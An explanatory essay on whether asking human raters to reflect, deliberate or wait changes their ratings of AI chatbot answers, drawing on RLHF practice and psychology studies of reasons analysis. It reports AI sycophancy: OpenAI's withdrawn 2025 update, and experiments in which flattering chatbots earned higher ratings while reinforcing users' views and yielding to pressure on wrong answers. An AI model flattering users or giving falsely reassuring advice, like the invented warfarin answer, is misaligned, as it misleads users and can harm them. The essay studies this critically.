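# Does asking people to reflect improve or worsen their ratings of AI answers?

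## What raters are asked, and what would make a rating better

Raters, whether paid annotators or ordinary users, judge the answers of AI chatbots by pressing a button, picking the better of two texts or filling in a questionnaire. Developers use these ratings to train new models, and both developers and researchers use them to measure whether a chatbot helps its users. In an immediate rating, the simplest kind, the rater reads the answer and judges it without being asked to reflect. Whoever collects the ratings could instead ask raters to write down their reasons first, deliberate in an orderly way or wait a day. Researchers disagree about whether such requests improve ratings, partly because a rating can be better in one way without being better in another.

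### Ways of collecting ratings

The easiest rating to give is a thumb up or down. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the version that ChatGPT users saw in May 2023. Pressing either thumb opened a window with room for a comment and checkboxes about whether the answer was helpful, true and harmless. Users who had the chatbot rewrite its answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. The paper concludes that this design encourages simple, frequent feedback on performance and discourages discussion among users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes upvotes and downvotes as effortless but ambiguous. A thumb down on a medical answer, for example, may mean that the answer was wrong, too long or unwelcome. The taxonomy classes long surveys as onerous and survey responses as clear.

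Scales carry more information. A typical one, from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), runs from 1, for an incorrect or unhelpful answer, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. A single number combines several qualities, so some researchers ask about each one separately. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants used two health chatbots and rated each on six points, including helpfulness, fit to their own situation and ease of use, then compared the two directly.

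That last step is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater chooses the better of two answers to the same request. According to Lambert, this is the usual way to collect preferences for training. In many versions, raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale, such as a five-step scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-step scale that forces them to lean one way. Comparisons are attractive because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the preferred answer is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

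Some paid annotators get much fuller instructions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the ones they used in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with about 40,000 comparisons gathered for the chip company NVIDIA. Each rater scores both answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or a contradiction. The rater then compares the answers on a six-step scale with no tie, but may reject both. Every helpfulness score needs a written rationale of 50 to 250 words, and the comparison needs a shorter one. Raters may check facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. Overall helpfulness should count most in the comparison, followed by correctness and then clarity, while length counts only when everything else is equal. Ratings made this way take some deliberation, although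 nobody designed the procedure to test the effect of reflection.

Other studies collect judgments later. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants completed a questionnaire after each session and an additional one after the last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) collected ratings right after a single chatbot session and followed up with participants seven days later.

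### From ratings to training and to claims of benefit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train language models. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests. They collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

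The reward model assigns each answer a number, r. In the usual formula, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give in a more general form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers answer A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

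The formula does not account for how the rater arrived at the choice. A choice made in four seconds counts the same as one made in an hour. A slight preference often counts the same as a strong one, because developers have commonly reduced graded comparisons to a plain choice before training. A developer can therefore change what the model learns by changing what raters do before they choose, and this change may not be visible in the final data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that ratings are closer to survey answers than to measurements of a stable inner preference, which makes collecting them a matter of survey design.

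Developers also use ratings to judge whether a new model benefits users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company tests new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Thumbs ratings can also be used in training. OpenAI used them this way in its April 2025 update, which it withdrew for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a developer uses thumbs ratings for both training and testing, the tests may miss a bias that the ratings introduced in training.

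### Two examples

In the first of two invented cases, a user asks a chatbot for a note to a colleague whose father has died, and gets two drafts. The plain note reads, "I was so sorry to hear about your father. I'm thinking of you. No need to reply." The fuller note runs to three paragraphs, with a passage on the love a father leaves behind, an offer of help at work and a closing line of verse. Neither contains a mistake, so the choice depends mostly on taste and a little on how well the two colleagues know each other. Lambert similarly contrasts asking which of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States, which has one right answer.

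In the other case, a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether it is safe to add ibuprofen for a sore back. The reassuring answer is friendly and well organised, and says ibuprofen is fine with food. The warning answer is short and rather blunt. It says the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, so the user should ask a pharmacist about a different painkiller. The reassuring answer is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of its tone.

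Some raters would not rate the second pair, because Wang and colleagues told theirs to flag requests for medical advice and leave them unrated. Ordinary users with a thumb button have no such rule, and they are also the least likely to have a drug reference open.

### Three ways of asking for reflection

In what psychologists call reasons analysis, a rater writes down what she likes and dislikes about each answer before she rates it. The rationales in *HelpSteer3-Preference* differ slightly, because Wang and colleagues' instructions put the scores before the explanations. The two can still overlap, since a rater who knows she will have to explain her scores may start composing the explanation while she is still reading.

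Deliberation adds a structure, which matters because it directs the rater's attention. She might have to check each claim against a reference, judge correctness before overall quality, make the best case for the answer she likes less, or discuss both answers with another rater. If she only has to give reasons, she can write whatever comes to mind, which for the warfarin question may be the friendly tone. She will probably find the error if she has to look up both drugs.

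Finally, waiting requires only time between reading an answer and rating it. A night's delay may let a first impression fade. It may also give the user new information, since by morning they may have sent the condolence note and had a reply. A survey a week later will usually mix these two effects. If people also rated the answer immediately, they may remember that rating and stick to it.

### Five standards for a better rating

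Suppose that one of these prompts changes which answer raters choose. Whether the new ratings are better depends on what one compares them with.

The most familiar way to judge ratings is to compare them with expert opinion or facts. For the two medicines, researchers can count how many raters pick the answer that a pharmacist or a drug reference supports. For the condolence notes, they could still assemble a panel, perhaps of hospice chaplains, but a rater who disagrees with the chaplains has not made a mistake.

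Checking whether a rating is stable is easy and requires no experts. The same rater is shown the same pair again, ideally after she has forgotten it, to see whether she makes the same choice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, along with stability across equivalent wordings, success in predicting actual choices, and coherence with related attitudes. But stability is easy to overrate, because a rater can be wrong about warfarin every time. A rule can also produce stable choices. Wang and colleagues tell raters who consider two answers tied to lean towards the shorter one, so a rater with no view on condolence notes who follows that rule will choose the plain note every time.

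A rating may also be better because it predicts what happens next, such as whether the user sends the note, takes the pill, returns to the chatbot or is still satisfied a month later. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) judged a survey question by how well it predicted whether people came back the next day, though it studied social media recommendations, not AI answers. Returning is only weak evidence of satisfaction, and both are weak evidence of benefit. Still, developers have learned from experience that later outcomes matter. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

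A fourth standard is consistency with the rater's other judgments. If a rater has marked down florid prose in twenty other letters and then picks the fuller note, the inconsistency may be a slip or an exception made for a good reason. Consistency also doesn't show what the rater was judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own reading consistently, the developer will not learn from that consistency that they were answering different questions.

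The remaining standard is the rater's own later approval, meaning whether she stands by her earlier rating when she sees it again. This differs from stability, which compares two fresh choices. A user might now prefer the fuller note and yet approve of having chosen the plain one, given how little she knew then about the colleague. She might also repeat a choice out of habit and, when asked, admit that she thinks little of it. One reason to use this standard comes from a model of online behaviour that researchers describe on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, in which an impulsive self makes choices that a more reflective self comes to regret. Few surveys ask directly whether people stand by their earlier ratings. The follow-up survey in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension about the risks of chatbots, comes close. Participants learned whether their trust in chatbots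 had risen, fallen or stayed level between two weekly ratings, and explained what they had been thinking when they gave the later one, though a person can explain a rating without endorsing it. Later approval is also the closest of the five standards to what philosophers call reflective endorsement, the approval a person gives, or would give, after due consideration.

Data collectors often report how much raters agree with each other. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but they calculated it after removing outlying ratings and pairs on which raters differed widely. When a question has a correct answer, agreement among competent raters is some evidence that they have found it, but for condolence notes it is evidence that they share a taste or were given the same instruction.

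### When the standards pull apart

A rater who lists reasons before choosing between the condolence notes might pick the fuller one because its strengths are easier to name. It mentions the father, offers practical help and ends well, while the plain note's appeal is harder to put into words. If the same reasons occur to her next time and she applies the same criteria to other letters, her ratings become more stable and more consistent. But if she sends the fuller note and a week later wishes she had sent three sentences, the prompt to list reasons has made her rating a worse predictor of her satisfaction, and she may well disown it.

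In the medicines example, a rater who consults a drug reference switches his preference from the reassuring answer to the warning, which makes his rating more factually accurate. But his first, uninformed rating may better predict which advice users will follow, because many of them will like the reassuring answer for the same reasons he did and take the ibuprofen. Few people would say he should have skipped the reference, but a company forecasting what users will do may need his first rating, while a company trying to prevent harm needs his second.

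The same prompt can also affect the two cases differently. Listing reasons could make a rater who knows no pharmacology more attached to the wrong answer, because they have now written an argument for it. Waiting a week could improve the rating of the notes, if the user has seen how the colleague took hers, but worsen the rating of the medicines answers, if the user remembers only that one was kind. Whether people behave this way needs to be tested, and much of the controlled evidence concerns jams, posters and other everyday choices rather than AI answers.

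There are three competing views of that evidence. One is that giving reasons distorts judgment, because people write down what is easy to put into words and then choose accordingly. Another is that deliberation corrects judgment, because people who rate quickly favour whatever pleases them at first sight. The third, which Ghafouri and colleagues defend for many ambiguous or value-laden questions, is that raters often have no settled opinion to uncover by reflecting, and instead form a preference while they answer.

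## The case against asking for reasons

The main evidence that giving reasons distorts judgment comes from three experiments that the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published in the early 1990s. Participants judged strawberry jams, college courses and posters. In each experiment, people who first explained their feelings made different judgments from people who did not, and worse ones by the standard the researchers had chosen. None of the participants rated AI answers, and raters comparing two chatbot replies may not behave like students tasting jam. But the participants were told to write down why they liked or disliked something before scoring it, and a data collector might give raters similar instructions to make them more careful.

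### Jams and expert tasters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of five jams with those of experts. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in a teaching demonstration for the video journal JoVE. The jams ranged from excellent to poor, having ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. After tasting them, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The experimenter told them that this was only to organise their thoughts and that they would not have to hand it in. The control group instead wrote about how they had chosen their major. The experimenter then threw the sheets away. A second experimenter, who did not know which group each student was in, asked the student to rate each jam from 1 to 9 and put the form into a covered box.

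The researchers then calculated how closely each student's order of preference matched the experts' order. A rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five jams without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) / 20

The average correlation was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among the students who had listed reasons, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from *Open Minded* by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. A student who swapped the experts' first and third jams, and also their fourth and fifth, would get a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 takes much more disagreement, for example ranking the experts' second-best jam first, their worst second, their best third, their fourth-best fourth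 and their middle one last.

An average near zero means that the reason-listers' preferences had almost nothing to do with the experts'. If they had preferred the jams the experts rated worse, the average would have been negative. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but with about 25 students in each, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the reported one.

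### Rating every feature of a course

In their second study, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students about courses they could take the following semester, and compared the students' choices with expert opinion, which here meant student evaluations of the courses. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did.

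Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for each result. They argue that listing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose, and that evaluating every attribute makes judgments more moderate, so people distinguish less between good and bad options.

The attribute task matters because it resembles the forms some paid annotators fill in. Suppose a rater scores the two answers about warfarin and ibuprofen on correctness, clarity, friendliness, organisation and length. She gives the warning answer 9, 6, 3, 5 and 7, and the reassuring answer 1, 7, 9, 8 and 6. On correctness alone, the warning is ahead by 8 points. If she weights all five features equally, the warning averages 6.0 and the reassuring answer 6.2, so the dangerous answer wins. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues' instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* specify which qualities should count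 most, but the students had no such guidance. A checklist could therefore do harm, though the course experiment cannot show whether checklists do so with AI answers.

Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, later modified the course experiment and asked students which courses they intended to take after reading descriptions of them. Students who reflected on their decision process took in the information less systematically than the control group and generally distinguished less between important and unimportant facts. They also indicated that they had not weighted the information as they should have. Their judgments therefore also did badly by the standard of the rater's own later approval, and one cannot argue that these students had simply adopted new criteria and were content with them.

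### Posters, and satisfaction weeks later

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since a student who prefers a different brand from the experts loses nothing by ignoring them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raised this objection to the two earlier studies in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). The researchers therefore designed an experiment in which people chose something, took it home and later reported how happy they were with it.

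The participants were 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Each sat about three metres from five posters. Two reproduced paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and had been popular in a pretest. The other three, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats, were humorous and had been much less popular. Half of the women, chosen at random, had half a page per poster to explain why they liked or disliked it. The others answered questions about their major, choice of university and career plans. As in the jam experiment, the experimenter threw the reasons away before the participants rated the posters from 1 to 9.

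The experimenter then said that the study was over and that, as a surprise, each participant could take a poster home. She left the room while they chose. The posters were rolled up in bins with the blank side out, so she could not see which one a participant had picked. The researchers worked out the choices later by counting the remaining posters.

| Poster | Average rating, control group | Average rating, reason-listers | Taken home, control group | Taken home, reason-listers |
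|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 7 of 21 | 5 of 22 |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 13 of 21 | 9 of 22 |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0 of 21 | 2 of 22 |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0 of 21 | 4 of 22 |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 1 of 21 | 2 of 22 |

In the control group, 20 of 21 women took an art poster. Of the 22 women who listed reasons, 14 took an art poster and eight took a humorous one. The women who listed reasons still rated the art posters higher on average, but listing reasons cut the gap from about 3.2 points to about 0.6.

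At the end of the semester, a different experimenter telephoned the participants and reached 40 of them. The average delay was 25 days, not counting the first eight participants, whom the researchers had tested a semester earlier and called after about 188 days. Excluding those eight hardly changed the results. The caller asked whether the participant still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it now, and how much she would sell it for. The researchers put the answers on a common scale where 0 is the average for all participants. The control group scored 0.26 and the reason-listers −0.26, a statistically significant difference.

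Just before choosing, the reason-listers rated the poster they were about to take slightly higher than the control group rated theirs, so the later difference did not arise because they had liked their posters less from the start. The difference also remained after the researchers adjusted for these ratings. The spread between a participant's highest and lowest ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that listing reasons had not made all the posters seem alike. The result also goes against people's well-known tendency to like something more once they have chosen it, which should have helped both groups feel satisfied.

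The experiment is much weaker evidence about who was dissatisfied, and why. Wilson and colleagues expected the unhappiest participants to be the women who had listed reasons and taken a humorous poster, and those women did have the lowest average satisfaction, −0.45. But the caller had reached only six of them, and they had no real comparison group, because just one woman in the control group had taken a humorous poster. The researchers acknowledge that these subgroups are extremely small and that participants sorted themselves into them by choosing a poster.

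One subgroup result also doesn't fit the researchers' theory. Reason-listers who took an art poster should have been as happy as the control group, because their choice agreed with most people's unprompted taste. They averaged −0.10, while the control group's art-takers averaged 0.23. With 14 and 19 people, this could easily be chance, or some of the reason-listers may have picked the less suitable of the two paintings. It could also mean that listing reasons reduces satisfaction for some reason unrelated to switching posters. The results for the humorous posters may have a simpler explanation too, since people may tire of a humorous poster faster than a Monet, whatever led them to choose it. To test that, the researchers would have needed more people who chose a humorous poster without being asked for reasons.

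### How listing reasons could change a rating

Wilson and colleagues assume that people usually weigh features well enough to end up with something they like, even if they cannot say how they did it. When asked why they like it, they mention whatever comes to mind easily and sounds plausible. The researchers give the example of a person who enjoys a Monet but can explain her reaction only by mentioning some unpleasant colours and a boring haystack. She then takes these reasons as a guide to her own opinion, giving more weight to the features she named and less to the others, and her rating changes to match. Later she forgets the reasons, returns to her usual weights and earlier opinion, which is called reversion, and regrets her choice.

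The poster study supports the first part of this account fairly well. Participants who listed reasons gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the art posters, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20. If these reasons had reflected the participants' spontaneous taste, they should have been much more favorable to the art posters, which the control group strongly preferred. Presumably it is easier to explain why a poster of a cat on a rope is funny than why one of water lilies is beautiful.

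An assistant also read each participant's reasons and estimated from them how much she liked each poster. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the participant's own ratings, but matched the poster she took home less closely, at 0.58. The high correlation with ratings does not show that the reasons shaped the ratings, because participants who had already settled on a rating and wrote reasons to justify it would produce the same figure. The researchers did not measure what participants thought of the posters beforehand, so the evidence that listing reasons changed anyone's mind is the difference from the control group.

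Reversion has the least direct support. Wilson and colleagues infer it from the lower satisfaction weeks later and from earlier studies, in which the attitudes people expressed after analysing their reasons were poor predictors of their later behaviour. They did not ask participants to rate all five posters again, which would have shown whether the old order of preference had returned. They say their explanation needs more direct tests.

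The two condolence notes from the first section show how the process might work with AI answers. Call the plain note A and the fuller one B. Suppose that only tone and specific detail matter to a particular user. She scores A at 9 for tone and 4 for detail, and B at 5 for tone and 8 for detail. Her overall rating is a weighted average:

rating = w × tone + (1 − w) × detail

When she isn't asked for reasons, she gives tone a weight of 0.7, so A gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 and B gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9. She therefore prefers A, the plain note.

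Now the chatbot asks for her reasons before she rates. B's strengths are easier to name, so she writes more about detail than tone. If the weights swap, A gets 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 and B gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1, so she now prefers B, even though her view of each note's tone and detail hasn't changed. A week after sending B, her old weights have returned. She values B at 5.9 and wishes she had sent A, which she values at 7.5.

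With these scores, her choice changes only if the weight on tone falls below 0.5. If listing reasons lowered that weight from 0.7 to 0.6, A's lead would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.8, but she would still choose A. A developer who recorded only pairwise choices would miss small shifts like this, except between answers that were already close. Averages can also hide changes in individual choices. In the poster study, the reason-listers' average ratings still favoured the art posters, although a good number of individuals chose something else.

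If preferences revert, the user who sent the fuller note may regret it and say so, but a paid annotator will probably never see the notes again. The rating she gave while she was giving detail more weight than tone stays in the training data. A reward model fitted to many such ratings would learn to favour specific detail, even if most annotators had gone back to preferring the plain note by the following week. This argument extrapolates from findings about posters and assumes that raters' reasons lean the same way. If some people found tone easier to describe and others found detail easier, their errors would partly cancel out.

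### Objections to the jam study

Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows much about the harm of thinking. In the MIT Press Reader excerpt, they point out that the students' ratings closely matched the liking expressed in their reasons. Students who suspected that the researchers would compare the two may have matched them deliberately. On this view, the experiment pressured students to be consistent in a way that an ordinary decision would not.

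The design of the experiments answers part of this objection. The experimenter threw the reasons away and the ratings were anonymous, so students had little cause to expect anyone to compare the two. Pressure to be consistent also cannot explain why the reasons in the poster study favoured the humorous posters in the first place. But people may want to be consistent in their own eyes, and neither precaution prevents that.

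Which explanation is right may not matter much to people collecting ratings of AI answers. If a rater adjusts her score to fit the reasons she has just written, the request for reasons has still changed the score. The pressure to do this could well be stronger in annotation work than in the laboratory, because the developer keeps her reasons and may use them to judge her work. Asking for the score first, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* does, may reduce the problem.

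Their other objection is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them. By then the flavours may have blurred together in memory, leaving students to rely on whatever was easy to remember and describe. Newell and Shanks found a footnote in the original paper about an early version of the experiment, in which participants gave their reasons for each jam straight after tasting it. Those participants agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of them, so Newell and Shanks call the result only suggestive.

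If blurred memory caused the effect, it should be much weaker for AI answers, because a rater can reread both answers while writing about them. But two other experiments suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. In the poster study, participants wrote their reasons while sitting in front of the posters, and their preferences still shifted.

Newell and Shanks themselves describe the other experiment, by the social psychologist Nalini Ambady. She had earlier found that when people watched 10-second clips of college teachers, their ratings of traits such as enthusiasm and confidence correlated strongly (above 0.70) with the assessments of students who had spent a semester in those teachers' classes. In the follow-up, one group simply rated how effective each teacher was. Another counted backwards from 1,000 in nines while watching, a third spent a minute after each clip listing reasons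 for their ratings, and a fourth waited a minute before rating. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which were about equally accurate.

Ambady's participants gave their reasons one clip at a time, as the five early jam tasters had, yet they still did worse. Waiting a minute did no harm, so the damage seems to have come from producing reasons rather than from the delay. The standard for judging accuracy is also better than in the jam study, because students who have taken a course know a good deal about how well it was taught. However, a first impression of a person is very different from a judgment about text.

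Newell and Shanks also question whether the ratings got worse at all. They argue that few studies show that giving reasons leads to objectively worse choices, rather than choices that agree less with other people's. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, part of an earlier exchange, they had described participants in this research as making objectively poorer decisions and sometimes feeling more regret. The later wording is more accurate for the jam study but fits the poster study less well, because the standard there was the participants' own reports.

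### Do people know their real reasons?

That exchange was mainly about whether people are aware of the causes of their choices. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) had argued that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann offered the experiments on reasons as a counterexample. He argued that if being asked for reasons changes people's attitudes, they probably did not know what their original attitudes were based on.

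Uhlmann considered another explanation, that thinking about reasons brings up relevant information people had overlooked. He said nobody had shown that this happens. He also argued that new information that really mattered to people should have continued to matter to them. Instead, they later acted less in line with their attitudes and were less satisfied with their choices.

Shanks and Newell accepted the findings but disagreed that they show unconscious choice. In their view, people who choose intuitively and people who choose after listing reasons both know the basis for their choice when they make it, even though the basis differs. They add that such studies support the idea that people construct their preferences and that deliberation can influence those preferences, sometimes for the worse.

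Uhlmann's question about satisfaction is a good one, but it does not settle the matter, because genuine information can stop mattering to someone. A participant may really have found the cat funny, enjoyed it for a few days and then stopped finding it funny. Someone who lists reasons may also notice a true but minor fact, give it too much weight for an hour and then forget it. In either case, the person would regret the choice without having had a hidden, truer set of reasons.

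Both sides accept that asking for reasons can change what people choose and leave some of them less happy. If Uhlmann is right, the immediate rating is closer to what the rater cares about, and her written rationale may be a poor guide to it. If Shanks and Newell are right, the rationale may accurately explain a rating that she would not have given if she hadn't been asked for reasons. Either way, a developer who reads the rationales to learn why people gave their immediate ratings could be misled.

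### The replication record

Neither the jam nor the poster experiment appears to have had a preregistered replication, in which researchers fix the method and analysis before collecting data. This is a serious gap for such often-cited findings. Both experiments were small, with 49 and 43 participants. Published effects from studies that small tend to be exaggerated, because a small study usually needs a large difference to reach statistical significance. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's demonstration teaches the method and presents the original results, so it does not fill the gap.

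Several looser follow-ups had similar results. Tordesillas and Chaiken found poorer use of information in their version of the course study, and Ambady found less accurate judgments of teachers. Wilson's own group reported in a number of studies that analysing reasons changes people's attitudes. These findings make it unlikely that the jam result was pure chance, but the studies used different materials and measures, so they are little help in estimating the size of the effect on preferences. A related claim, that distraction improves complex choices, failed a large test, which is another reason for some caution.

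The closest thing to a rigorous check comes from research on memory for faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler, who later co-authored the jam study, and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who had listed American states and their capitals. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. It resembles the proposed effect of listing reasons because putting something into words seems to interfere with a judgment that does not depend on words.

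Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment across many laboratories in *Registered Replication Report*. They ran two sets of preregistered replications, which differed only in whether participants described the robber before or after an unrelated filler task. Participants who described him straight after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than the control group, while those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. The effect was real, but it was smaller than first reported and depended heavily on timing.

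The replications make the jam finding somewhat more believable but do not confirm it. They show that describing something can impair a later judgment about it, and they were run under conditions that leave little room for selective reporting. Because the effect depends on timing, there is also some support for Newell and Shanks's point about students who had tasted everything before they wrote. However, recognising a face has a right answer and involves no preference, so the replications cannot show whether describing a thing changes how much people like it. AI answers also differ from faces and jam because they are made of words. A rater can quote the sentence she objects to, although tact and tone may still be hard to describe.

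### The authors' own limits

Wilson and his colleagues made a narrower claim than the popular lesson that too much thinking is bad. Newell and Shanks quote the jam paper's conclusion that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". In the poster paper, Wilson and his colleagues insist that they are not attacking introspection in general. They note that other kinds of reflection, such as concentrating on a feeling without explaining it, do not have the same effect, and that people who know a subject well seem less affected.

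They also say that some first reactions deserve to change. Their examples are racial prejudice and the fear of public speaking, where examining one's reasons might help even if the effect did not last. The same could be true of a rater who marks an answer down for its dialect or likes an answer because it flatters her. Even if her spontaneous weights are stable and truly her own, a developer would have good reason not to train a model on them.

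Another limit is that their participants thought about their reasons only briefly. Longer, deeper analysis might have had different results. The only evidence they offer on this is discouraging, since people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. But four short exercises are not the same as an hour of careful study, and these participants had no new facts to study.

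Listing reasons should change a judgment only if the reasons that come to mind conflict with the person's first reaction. Someone who says they like a painting for its pleasant colours will go on liking it, even if the colours had nothing to do with their reaction. And for some things, the reasons that come to mind easily are also the real ones. The researchers give the example of a can opener, which people like for a few obvious reasons. An answer about warfarin may be similar for a pharmacist, who can say in one sentence what is wrong with the reassuring reply, but not for a user who can comment only on its tone.

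## The case for asking raters to deliberate

People who want raters to deliberate distrust first reactions, which Wilson and his colleagues mostly trusted. They argue that raters who judge at once reward an AI for pleasing them, and that raters who have to check, justify or argue would reward it for being right. Experiments with AI answers support the first claim well, but most of the evidence for the second comes from other tasks, such as judging whether a web page matches a search.

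### What immediate ratings reward

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read a dispute based on posts to a Reddit forum where members vote on who is in the wrong. The researchers picked disputes in which members had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant took the poster's point of view and read one AI response, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the vote. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

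In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. If a Reddit vote is the standard, participants in the first experiment gave the worse advice higher quality ratings. In the second experiment, only the participant knew what had happened, so it is harder to tell when the sycophantic chatbot was wrong.

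Each participant saw only one kind of response, so the 9% does not show how often a rater would choose flattery in a direct comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one questioned the user's views. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

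The participants' reasons complicate the argument for deliberation. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to cite its objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So they don't seem to have mistaken flattery for good advice. They chose the chatbot they wanted to talk to, and many might make the same choice after an hour's thought.

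Later outcomes are a better reason to distrust these choices. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed their problems with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). So an immediate choice may predict what people enjoy but not what is good for them.

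Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. They told one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On average, they rated the strongly sycophantic version 4.47 out of 5 for respect. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 and also scored lowest for satisfaction.

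The policy questions had no correct answers, and the accuracy figures came from a different task, so these participants were not marking down correct answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, which Naveed and Fain did not control separately. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default, so ratings did not simply rise with the amount of flattery, perhaps because the default model was already fairly sycophantic. On one set of survey questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, when 50% would have been neutral.

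### Expectations and warnings

Ratings also depend on what users have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first saw a web page that described their model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after using it to produce an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

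Participants who had read the flattering description started with higher ratings than those who had read the unflattering one, and the gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description. Participants' opinion of the model rose when it had exceeded their expectations, but doing better work did not make them significantly more likely to raise it. A one-standard-deviation increase in how far the model met expectations went with an improvement of about half a standard deviation in each of the two ratings.

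The lack of a measured link between the quality of the finished work and participants' opinions of the model is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human judges, who agreed with each other just as weakly. Scores that noisy can hide a real relationship, although they did differ between strong and weak models. In addition, participants rated a model as a whole after a session, whereas annotators usually rate single answers.

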